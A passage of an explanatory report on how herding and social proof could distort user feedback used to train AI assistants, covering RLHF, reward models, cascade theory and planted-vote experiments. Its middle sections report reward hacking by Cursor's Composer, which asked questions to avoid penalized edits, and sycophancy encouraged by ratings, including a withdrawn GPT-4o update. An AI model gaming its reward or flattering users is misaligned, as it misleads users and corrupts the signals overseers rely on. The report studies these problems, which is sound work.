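# Herding and social proof in user feedback used to train AI assistants

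## What user feedback is and how it becomes a reward

User feedback is any signal about an AI assistant's reply that comes from its users rather than from paid raters. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on their replies, and ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. Developers use these reactions to compare versions of a model and, in some cases, to train the next one.

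Psychologists and economists have long studied how ratings go wrong in other settings. People often treat other people's choices as evidence of what is good, which psychologists call social proof. This can lead to herding, in which seeing earlier ratings shifts a person's own rating or choice. An assistant trained on herded ratings would partly learn the preferences of whoever happened to rate first. Whether this can happen depends on what users see when they rate a response and how the developer uses the rating.

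### From a click to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which records which replies people liked or preferred, and use it to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a reply will be rated. Finally, they adjust the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The technical literature calls the assistant model the policy because it is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability.

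The last step of training needs scores for far more replies than people could read, so a reward model predicts how raters would score them. If the reward model learns a quirk in the ratings, the assistant is trained to satisfy that quirk too.

In the early versions of RLHF, the ratings came from paid workers following written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, added clicks from users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and they do so on about one reply in a thousand. The team gathered a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. An excellent answer therefore got the same label as a bad one if its reader closed the app without leaving a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the team raised the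 share of hearted replies in the training set to 10%. They then trained a fairly small language model, the reward model, to predict the label. In the last step, the policy wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely.

Left alone, this procedure would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the quantity they maximize is:

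average reward − β × (distance between the policy and the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β is a number the developer picks. A large β keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour, while a small one lets it change more to raise its score. Optimization pressure is how hard training pushes the policy towards high-scoring replies. It depends on β and on the weight of each reward, since developers rarely use only one. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both scored by models trained on paid raters' work, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

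OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same arrangement for ChatGPT, with many reward signals whose relative weights shape the final behaviour. In April 2025, the company released a GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

### Two forms of label

Preference data come in two common shapes. One is the pairwise choice, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives reply A the score a and reply B the score b, then

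P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick A. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply a person actually chose. It is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so a less expected choice changes the scores more. If 75 people in 100 prefer one reply to another, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points, regardless of why they prefer it.

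The other kind of feedback is a binary click, where a user either reacted to a reply or did not. The reward model gives each reply a single score u and converts it to a click probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). The arithmetic is nearly the same as for pairs, but the comparison is much less controlled. Both replies in a pair answer the same question from the same person, so the topic and the person's mood cannot explain the choice between them. Clicks come from different people asking different things at different times, so anything that predicts a click can affect the score.

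*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Meta's AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of the quality of the reply. The team kept trained annotators' choices between pairs of replies as its main reward. It used two models of user behaviour only to help pick good examples for further training. One predicted a thumbs-up, and the other predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

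Some methods skip the reward model. Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains the policy directly on single thumbs up or down. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does something similar with its autocomplete feature, Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The best policy is therefore to show a suggestion only when acceptance is at least 25% likely. The model they trained on a fuller version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

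### The signals, and who can see them

The most familiar kind of user feedback is the thumbs signal, an optional thumb or emoji that a user clicks to rate one reply. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs click may send the entire conversation into training even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude, under which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's identity before using it, and may train on it. In this report, feedback is "private" if users can't see one another's ratings, even if the company can.

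Users also give feedback without clicking anything, for example by answering a chatbot's reply with a complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on such messages directly. In one of its examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. The method adds the objection to the original prompt and measures how this changes the model's probability for each word in its original reply. Training then lowers the probability of the words that became less likely and raises the probability of those that became more likely. Using this method on 14,000 logged conversations raised one small open model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%. But if the model gives way to a mistaken complaint after reading it, the method will teach it to make the same concession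 before anyone complains.

Coding tools offer firmer evidence, since programmers keep code that works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns user responses into rewards for its coding agent, Composer, and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor judges the result partly by how often the agent's edits stay in the user's code, which rose 2.28% in one test, and how often the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, which fell 3.13%.

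User feedback is usually private, but votes on public sites are an exception. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two models' answers to a question they asked, lets them vote, and publishes a ranking of models based on the votes. On discussion forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, users vote on answers written by people, and they can usually see each answer's current score.

| Signal | What the developer can record | Does the rater see other people's ratings? |
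|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A click on one reply | No |
| Emoji reaction | A heart or other emoji on one reply | No, in a one-to-one chat |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies the user picked | No |
| Follow-up message | The user's next message, or the fact that the user carried on | No |
| Accept or reject in a coding tool | Whether the user took the suggestion or kept the edit | No |
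| Vote on Arena | Which of two answers the visitor picked, or a tie | No votes on the two answers at hand, but the ranking of models is public |
| Vote on a forum answer | An up or down vote added to a running score | Usually yes |

### Why private clicks can still mislead

Herding in the strict sense requires raters to see earlier ratings, such as a vote count, score or ranking, before giving their own. A user who clicks thumbs up or down in a private chat sees no earlier ratings of the reply. A user who has read that a model tops some ranking may well rate more generously, but that generosity applies to all the model's replies, so it does little to make training favor one reply over another.

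Herding makes ratings depend on one another, so a thousand votes may contain only as much information as a handful of independent ones. Private ratings are closer to independent, and with enough of them, differences in individual taste average out. A bias that most raters share remains, and collecting ten times as many ratings only measures it more precisely. Of the four ways feedback can go wrong, only copying visible votes requires raters to see what others chose. That copying affects an assistant's training when its developer takes preference data from a site that displays scores.

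Selection of raters can bias feedback even when nobody else sees the ratings, because the people who rate, and the moments when they do, are not typical. Meta AI's users gave one heart per thousand replies, so Han and colleagues were learning from a small fraction of what users thought, and the hearts clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Nie and colleagues observed that users often leave no thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and react instead to the concrete answer that follows. A reward model trained on those clicks favours long answers over clarifying questions, even where the question made the answer good.

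People also like agreement, which encourages sycophancy, the practice of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up a cold and asks how many days to take them. A sycophantic reply gives a number of days, while an accurate one explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses. Some users will thank the assistant for the correction, but a user who cannot tell which reply is right may reward the one that fits what they already believed.

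The best-known evidence for this liking comes from raters in a research setting. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from Anthropic in 2024 and found that replies matching the user's beliefs were more likely to win. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that training then strengthens this tendency as mostly observational, because it does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. Product feedback has the further weakness that the person judging the replies is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt, which paid rating can avoid. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the same person should do both, given the risk of sycophancy.

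The last route is the model's own influence on the user who rates it. A reply affects the situation in which the user judges it, so training can teach the model to make that situation more favourable to a high rating. In Han and colleagues' data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, and the policy trained on hearts said goodbye more often. It is unclear whether saying goodbye prompts users to give a heart or is just more common in chats where they would have given one anyway.

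Composer is a clearer example of a model changing what its users get to judge. At one point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve the reward's purpose. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with simulated tests, since people trying to get work done are unforgiving. That seems right for code, which tends to fail visibly, but it is much less reassuring for flattery, because the user who has been misled is also the one giving the rating.

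When a company updates its model every few hours from user reactions, each user responds to replies that earlier users' reactions helped shape. Earlier users' tastes can therefore influence later users through the model, even when no votes are displayed.

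## Theory of herding: when visible choices lock in a worse option

When people can see earlier votes, an inferior option that takes an early lead may keep it however many more people choose, which is called lock-in. Later choices may instead move popularity back towards quality, which is called self-correction. Three mathematical models describe how a crowd can reach either outcome, and they differ mainly in their explanation of why people follow the crowd.

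### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that people can make a mistake by copying one another even if they all reason perfectly. In one example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has one private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A happens to choose first and goes to A.

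The second person can work out the first person's hint. That hint and her own cancel out, leaving only the 51% odds in favor of A, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

This is an information cascade, a sequence in which people rationally ignore their own judgement because of what earlier people chose. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often cascades settle on the worse option. In their basic model, people choose between two options one after another, in an order that everyone knows. The same option is better for everyone. Each person has a private signal, independent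 of the others and equally accurate, and sees every earlier choice but not the signals behind them. Everyone reasons correctly and knows that the others do too.

Suppose that signals are right 70% of the time, that both options are equally likely to be better at the start, and that people follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced. The first person follows her signal. The second person also follows his own, because it either agrees with her choice or leaves the evidence balanced, so his choice reveals his signal.

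If the first two people both chose A and the third person's signal favours B, she has two signals for A and one for B. Her own signal cancels one of the others, and the one that remains makes A 70% likely to be better, so she chooses A. She would also have chosen A if her signal had favoured it, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. If the first two people had chosen different options, their signals would have cancelled and the third person would have relied on her own signal alone. In general, a cascade begins as soon as one option is two choices ahead.

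The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two signals. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and otherwise the process starts again. So

P(wrong cascade) = 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%

Only about 1% of groups get through ten people without a cascade.

Private voting is far more accurate. If 11 people vote without seeing one another's choices, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, and with 101 people it is wrong less than once in ten thousand. A cascade has a 16% chance of being wrong however many people join it, about the same as a majority vote among five people who voted privately.

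The 16% depends on what undecided people do. Banerjee also assumes they follow their own signals, because this minimizes herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin instead. The second person's choice then reveals less about his signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%.

Each person in a cascade does better by copying than by relying on a single signal, but later people never learn from the signal that the copier ignored. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality". He points out that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Wolitzky (2022) gives another version of this remedy in an MIT lecture, *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*. If every hundredth person sees no earlier choices, and everyone knows which people these are, the others can eventually learn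 the right answer from those people alone.

A long cascade is also more fragile than it looks. In the 70% example, a person who sees a thousand identical choices should be only about 84% confident that the choice is right, because all but the first few carry no information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that one piece of public evidence can therefore break the cascade, even if it is no more informative than one person's private signal.

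Cascades also depend on people having only a few possible responses. If people could report exactly how confident they were, every report would reveal something about their own signal and learning would continue. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* includes a calculation for people who choose a point on a scale from 0 to 1. With signals that are right 70% of the time, going from three points to five cuts the typical long-run error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, going from three points to 49 makes no difference, because people immediately settle on the middle of the scale. By this reasoning, visible five-star ratings should produce less herding than visible thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, though perhaps not when raters have little idea which answer is right.

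A wrong cascade also cannot last if some people have private evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd. Wolitzky adds that a few experts can end a wrong cascade only if everyone recognizes them as experts. Otherwise, people will take an expert's dissent for a mistake.

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They chose one of two urns without revealing which, and privately showed each participant a ball drawn from it. The participants took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where it was rational to follow the early guesses.

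This shows that people can behave as the model predicts, at least over short sequences, but a wrong cascade may not last. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2007 experiment by Goeree and colleagues in which wrong majorities tended to correct themselves, although cascade theory predicted lock-in. A plausible reason is that some people trust their own signals more than they should. In the strict model, nobody breaks a cascade without new evidence, but when someone follows her own signal anyway, her choice gives later people new information.

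### Cumulative advantage

In a cascade, people copy others because they think others know something. Cumulative advantage is any process in which being ahead raises the chance of gaining more. It doesn't require that reasoning, and can arise just because a website puts popular items at the top of the page.

The classic model is Pólya's urn, which starts with one black and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each ball represents a vote for one of two equally good options, so each new voter picks an option with a probability equal to its current share of the votes.

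If the first draw is black, black now has two of the three balls and is twice as likely as white to come up next. Later draws matter less and less. By the thousandth, one more ball moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the share settles. Franchini (2025) notes in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, a review of such models, that an urn starting with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any share from 0 to 100%. In 40% of runs, therefore, one colour ends up with more than four-fifths of the balls.

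Starting with more balls reduces the role of luck. When the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, about two-thirds of runs end with a black share between 39% and 61%. A website could get a similar effect by collecting some votes before it shows anyone the count.

The urn also shows why herding is hard to detect afterwards. Franchini notes that draws from this urn follow the same probabilities as independent choices made at fixed odds, where the odds were picked at random beforehand. Suppose an answer on a forum has 800 of 1,000 votes. Researchers cannot tell from the voting record alone whether independent voters preferred it four to one or whether it got a few early votes by chance and later voters followed them. To find out, they have to run the same vote several times with separate groups.

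The basic urn is too simple for most purposes because it leaves out quality and assumes people copy exactly in proportion to popularity. Hill, Lane and Sudderth generalized it in 1980 by letting the chance of adding a black ball be any function of the current black share. The share tends to rise when that chance is higher than the share and fall when it is lower, so the share can settle only where the two are equal.

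Franchini gives an example with two products of equal appeal. Each new customer asks three earlier customers, chosen at random, what they bought, then buys the majority's choice with probability p and the other product otherwise. If p is below 5/6, the market drifts back to an even split whichever product led at first. If p is 0.9, one product ends up with about 85% of the market, and early luck can decide which one. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 is therefore enough to stop the market from correcting an early lead.

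### The marginal majority model

Gelastopoulos and colleagues also consider the quality of the options. They take two options, A and B, where A is less appealing, and ask how A's current share of the votes affects the chance that the next person picks it. They argue that many people focus mainly on which option is ahead and much less on the size of the lead. If so, the chance of picking A jumps when its share passes 50%, even if it leads by a single vote.

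Let M be the size of that jump, and let d be the difference in appeal, meaning how much more often people pick B than A when the two are level. Then the chance that the next person picks A when it has just taken the lead is

P(A, just ahead) = ½ + (M − d) / 2

If M is larger than d, more than half of people pick A as soon as it is slightly ahead, so its lead can sustain itself. Suppose that 55% of people pick B and 45% pick A when the votes are level, so that d is 10 percentage points. If M is 20 points, 55% pick A once it is slightly ahead, and it can stay ahead. If M is 6 points, only 48% do, and the lead tends to disappear.

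The locked-in lead can be small. If people react only to which option is ahead, A in the first case settles at 55% of the votes, whereas in the basic cascade model everyone eventually makes the same choice. A steady 55 to 45 lead for the worse of two answers would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

When M exceeds d, lock-in is possible but not certain, because A still has to get ahead by chance. The theorem also doesn't rule out lock-in when M is smaller. If people respond more and more strongly as a lead grows, A can stay ahead without any jump at 50%, usually with nearly everyone choosing it.

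To test the condition, Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments with 57 questions in total. Each experiment put the same questions to several separate groups, whose members answered in turn and saw some summary of the earlier answers. The team estimated d from people who saw no earlier answers, and M by comparing choices when A had 40–50% of the votes with choices when it had 50–60%. They counted a question as locked in if the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one group.

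| | Questions | Lock-in observed |
|---|---|---|
| Jump larger than the difference in appeal (M > d) | 28 | 27 (96%) |
| Jump no larger than the difference in appeal (M ≤ d) | 29 | 5 (17%) |

These figures use the same data to estimate the jump and to check for lock-in, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. The team therefore repeated the analysis 100 times on two of the experiments, estimating M from some groups and checking for lock-in in others. On average, lock-in occurred for 81% of the questions that met the condition and 20% of those that did not, a smaller difference than before but still a large one.

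More than half of the 27 successes come from an experiment by Macy and colleagues on political opinions, which was unusually favourable to the model. Participants learned only which party, Democrats or Republicans, had so far supported a statement more, so they could not respond to the size of the lead. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party less inclined to agree ended up as the more supportive one in at least one group.

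The other two experiments showed participants the actual counts, as a voting site usually would. Frey and van de Rijt asked 30 quiz questions, with mixed results. The jump was largest for geometry problems, smaller for art history and smallest for visual puzzles that needed no prior knowledge, which fits other evidence that people copy more when they are unsure. Van de Rijt asked seven questions, mostly about taste, and none of them locked in, even in groups where the less appealing option started with a planted lead of about 110 votes to 10.

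Other work also finds that lock-in depends on how close the options are. In a model by Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, each person's chance of answering correctly is

(1 − w) × I + w × S(x)

Here, I is the chance of being right when answering alone, w is the weight that people give to others, and x is the share of others who chose the right answer. S is an S-shaped curve that exaggerates majorities, so a 60% majority counts as about 69%. A group has only one possible outcome when w is small but two when w is large, and early answers then help to decide which one it reaches. If half of people would be right on their own, the change from one outcome to two comes when w passes 50%. If 70% would be right, a wrong majority can last only when w is above roughly 73%. Yang and Grenier reanalysed questions from four experiments that 40–60%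 of people answered correctly alone, and found signs of two separate outcomes in some of them.

*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) reports a similar pattern for sites that rank answers by votes. The more popular answer is reliably the better one when the difference in quality is large, but may not be when it is small. This matches the results from Music Lab, an online song market where the middling songs had the least predictable rankings.

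Lock-in can do considerable harm even though it mostly happens when d is small, because d compares how appealing the options are to the people choosing, and an appealing answer can be wrong. In the quiz experiment, Gelastopoulos and colleagues defined the less appealing option as the one that fewer people chose on their own, whether or not it was correct. If most voters cannot tell a sound proof from a plausible but faulty one, d is close to zero, and a slight early lead may be enough for the faulty proof to win.

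### What the models need before they apply to assistants

All three models require earlier ratings to affect later ones, but in different ways. In a cascade, raters must believe that the ratings they see contain information about which option is better. The urn model requires a running total that makes popular items more likely to gain votes. The marginal majority model requires the least information, since people only have to see which of two options is ahead.

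A forum that displays scores nearly meets these conditions, but private chats do not, because nearly every reply has only one reader. Even if another user asks the same question, the assistant will often word its reply differently. Group chats are an exception, because herding could occur when colleagues see one another's emoji reactions to the same reply.

Cumulative advantage could in principle arise without visible ratings. If a developer rewarded each style of reply by its total number of thumbs up, a style the assistant used more often would collect more of them, and training would then make the assistant use it even more. Han and colleagues' reward model avoids this because it predicts the chance that each reply gets a heart, so a style does not score higher just because users see it more often.

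## Experiments with planted votes and parallel markets

An item can become popular because it is good or because it got a lucky start. To separate these effects, researchers have planted random votes on real websites and watched how later voters responded. They have also set up several copies of the same market and compared what became popular in each. People followed visible votes in most of these experiments, but the results conflict on whether people also follow down-votes and whether a crowd recovers from a bad start.

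### Planted votes

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, planted votes on a social news site, where users share links and vote on one another's comments. According to a review, *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments to start with an extra up-vote, a down-vote or no planted vote. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference in the comments' later scores had to come from the planted votes rather than the comments' quality.

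The planted up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely in relative terms, so if 50 in 1,000 readers would normally vote a comment up, about 66 would do so after a planted up-vote. The up-voted comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. The planted down-votes attracted further down-votes but even more up-votes, and those comments finished with about the same scores as the ones the team had left alone.

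A planted vote can raise a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion of it. Suppose 8 readers vote a comment up and 2 vote it down, for a score of 6. If a planted vote draws attention to the comment and twice as many people vote in the same proportions, the score doubles to 12. The planted vote might also attract a different kind of voter, such as people who vote nearly everything up.

Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* how the team told these possibilities apart. They tracked whether each user voted up, voted down or abstained over time, and found little sign that planted votes changed the mix of people who voted. Within subgroups of users, the proportion of up-votes did change, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. Planted votes of both kinds also raised turnout. On a site where people tend to vote up, extra voters usually raise the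 score, which helps to explain why the down-voted comments recovered.

The difference matters to anyone who uses such votes as data, because higher turnout inflates a comment's net score without changing its share of up-votes, while a change of opinion distorts both.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, got different results on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked a new post every two minutes and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, at once or after a delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with comments. Four days later, they recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes. They collected about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments.

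| Experiment | What decided an item's place on the page | Final score after a planted up-vote | Final score after a planted down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | Time | 25% higher | No reliable change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | Votes | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | Votes, compared with other replies to the same post or comment | No reliable change | 37% lower |

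The results differ most on down-votes, which users of the first site corrected but Reddit users seemed to add to. The most likely reason is that the two sites order comments differently. On the first site, votes changed a comment's score but not its place on the page. Reddit moves items up or down according to their votes and by default displays only the top 200 comments on a post. In a long discussion, a single down-vote may be enough to hide a new comment from readers who might otherwise have corrected its score.

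Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the rise for posts to greater visibility, so their figures combine herding with the effect of position on the page. They could not separate the two because they did not record each comment's position.

The effect was also less even than the averages suggest. Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and the planted vote made the most difference among the few that scored highly. An up-vote made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. For comments, an up-vote did not reliably raise the average score, although tests comparing the full distribution of scores did detect a difference. Delaying the vote by up to an hour made little difference to posts but weakened the effect on comments.

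Planting more votes does not necessarily increase the effect. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which van de Rijt and his colleagues planted positive ratings on product reviews at Epinions. Reviews given four planted ratings later received 1.19 times as many positive ratings from other users as reviews given none, but only 0.91 times as many as reviews given one.

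These experiments all used items that most voters had never seen before. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016) worked with a telecommunications company whose customers often already knew the films they paid for. The company added a menu of recently popular films to its video-on-demand service and randomly changed their order and the number of "likes" beside them. The paper tentatively suggests that ratings are more robust to herding when buyers can learn about quality from other sources. People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, so visible ratings of its answers might sway them more than "likes" sway film buyers.

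### Eight histories of the same market

A planted vote tests the effect of one small change at a time. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) instead let popularity develop from zero in several parallel markets. They built Music Lab, a website where visitors could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands for free. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers.

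The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight groups, called "worlds", visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. If quality alone decided success, all eight worlds should have ended up with nearly the same hits.

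The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first run, the site showed the songs in a grid, shuffled for each visitor. In the second, it showed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

The team measured success by market share, which is a song's fraction of all the downloads in its world. To measure inequality, they used the Gini coefficient:

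G = (average difference in share between two songs) / (2 × average share)

G is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if a single song gets all the downloads.

Unpredictability compares the same song in different worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, and for each song the team averaged the difference in its share over those pairs:

u = average of |share in one world − share in another|

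A song with 5% of downloads in one world and 2% in another contributes 3 percentage points for that pair of worlds. The overall figure, U, is the average of u over all 48 songs. Some difference would arise by chance even if nobody copied anyone, so the team also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports a Gini coefficient between 0.2 and 0.25 when visitors saw no counts, 0.35 when they saw counts with the songs in random order, and 0.51 when the site also ranked the songs. Unpredictability was at most 0.005 without counts, 0.008 with counts in random order and 0.0127 with the ranked list. At that last level, a song's share typically differed by nearly 1.3 percentage points between two worlds, which is a lot when the average share is 2.1%. As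 Salganik and colleagues put it, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

The ranked list seems to have strengthened herding considerably. But the comparison between the two runs is less reliable than the comparisons within each run, because the team did not randomly assign people to the runs. Women made up 36% of participants in the first run and 74% in the second. Visitors to the second run also had to scroll down a column, while those in the first could see every song at once.

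Later experiments separated the effect of an item's position from that of its visible popularity. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) cites one by Hogg and Lerman in which position had twice as much effect as social influence. In another, Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking added more to unpredictability than visible popularity did.

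Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. They created 16 worlds. In half of them, visitors could see each picture's vote count, and more popular pictures appeared larger. Visible votes raised the Gini coefficient by 0.077, from about 0.62. They also raised the average difference in a picture's share between worlds by about one percentage point.

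This small replication had 549 voters, about 34 per world. The team had planned for 1,000 but stopped early because the site attracted too few visitors, and they changed their planned measure of unpredictability. Half of the worlds showed the pictures in a list ranked by votes, even where visitors saw no counts, so the comparison leaves out any herding caused by the ranking itself.

Epstein and colleagues also argue that unpredictability is not always harmful. Participants in worlds without visible votes tended to favour animals with heads, eyes and dog-like features, while those in some worlds with visible votes came to prefer eyeless sea creatures. The pictures that won votes were more varied within the worlds where votes were visible. That variety may be welcome when people are choosing which odd animal they like, but not when one of the options is a wrong answer.

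### Do visible votes change opinions or only attention?

The median Music Lab visitor played only one of the 48 songs, so most songs lost a potential download by not being played. Krumme and colleagues argue that the download counts affected only which songs people played, not what they thought of a song after hearing it.

They tested this idea with a two-step version of Pólya's urn. First, a visitor picks a song to play, with a probability that depends on the appeal of its title, its position on the screen and its download count. The visitor then downloads it with a fixed probability, which was taken from the independent group and does not depend on download counts. This model came close to the real results. For the ranked list, it gave a Gini coefficient of 0.52 and unpredictability of 0.012, compared with actual values of 0.51 and 0.0127.

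The model also suggests why the ranked list produced more herding. In its best fit to the first run, the appeal of the titles has about as much weight as 900 downloads spread across the songs, compared with 200 in the second run. Each world recorded only about 1,000 real downloads, so the counts outweighed the titles early in the second run but only near the end of the first.

Salganik and colleagues' published totals support the idea that download counts did little to change people's opinions. In the first run, visitors who could see the counts downloaded 30% of the songs they played, compared with 29% in the independent group. In the second run, the figures were 40% and 39%. These are averages over all the songs, so the rate could have risen for popular songs and fallen for others.

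Krumme and colleagues argue for the claim less directly. They found that the appeal of a song's title did not predict how often people downloaded it after playing it. But this result comes from the independent group, where nobody saw any counts, so it cannot prove that counts do not affect people's judgement.

Antenore and colleagues ran a music market with only ten songs in a supervised laboratory and found no effect of social influence, according to Epstein and colleagues. Participants had time to try every song, so they did not need other people's choices to decide where to start.

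This is hard to reconcile with Muchnik and colleagues' evidence that planted votes changed opinions. One possible reason is that people download a song for their own use, so a Music Lab visitor who copied the crowd's taste would end up with a song they did not enjoy, whereas people vote on a comment to judge it and lose nothing by going along with the crowd.

On a forum with many answers, visible votes could affect which answers people read, their opinions of those answers, and their willingness to vote. Only the last two effects could cause herding when users rate an assistant's replies, because someone who clicks thumbs up has already read the reply, and someone choosing between two answers can read both.

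### Lock-in or self-correction?

A difference between worlds does not show that an inferior option would have kept its lead in a longer experiment. In 2008, Salganik and Watts published a harsher test with 12,207 participants. They let a Music Lab market run for a while and then reversed the popularity chart in two worlds, swapping the positions and download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on for all 24 pairs.

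Salganik and Watts found that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. According to Epstein and colleagues, the reversal also reduced total downloads and weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity.

Van de Rijt drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. The reversal favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs, judging by choices in the independent group. In all 20, the worse song's lead shrank during the rest of the experiment. Although the best song restarted at the bottom of the page, it beat the worst song among the second half of visitors by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

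His argument depends on the same kind of condition as the generalized urn model. A worse option A can keep its lead over a better option B only if, at some level of popularity, the share of people who choose A is at least as large as A's current share of the votes.

In his example, 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first voters choose it. If later voters give equal weight to their own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once they have cast as many votes as the first group, A's total share falls to 75%. The next voters choose A only 45% of the time, so B starts to catch up even though everyone is herding.

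Van de Rijt found the same pattern in several older experiments:

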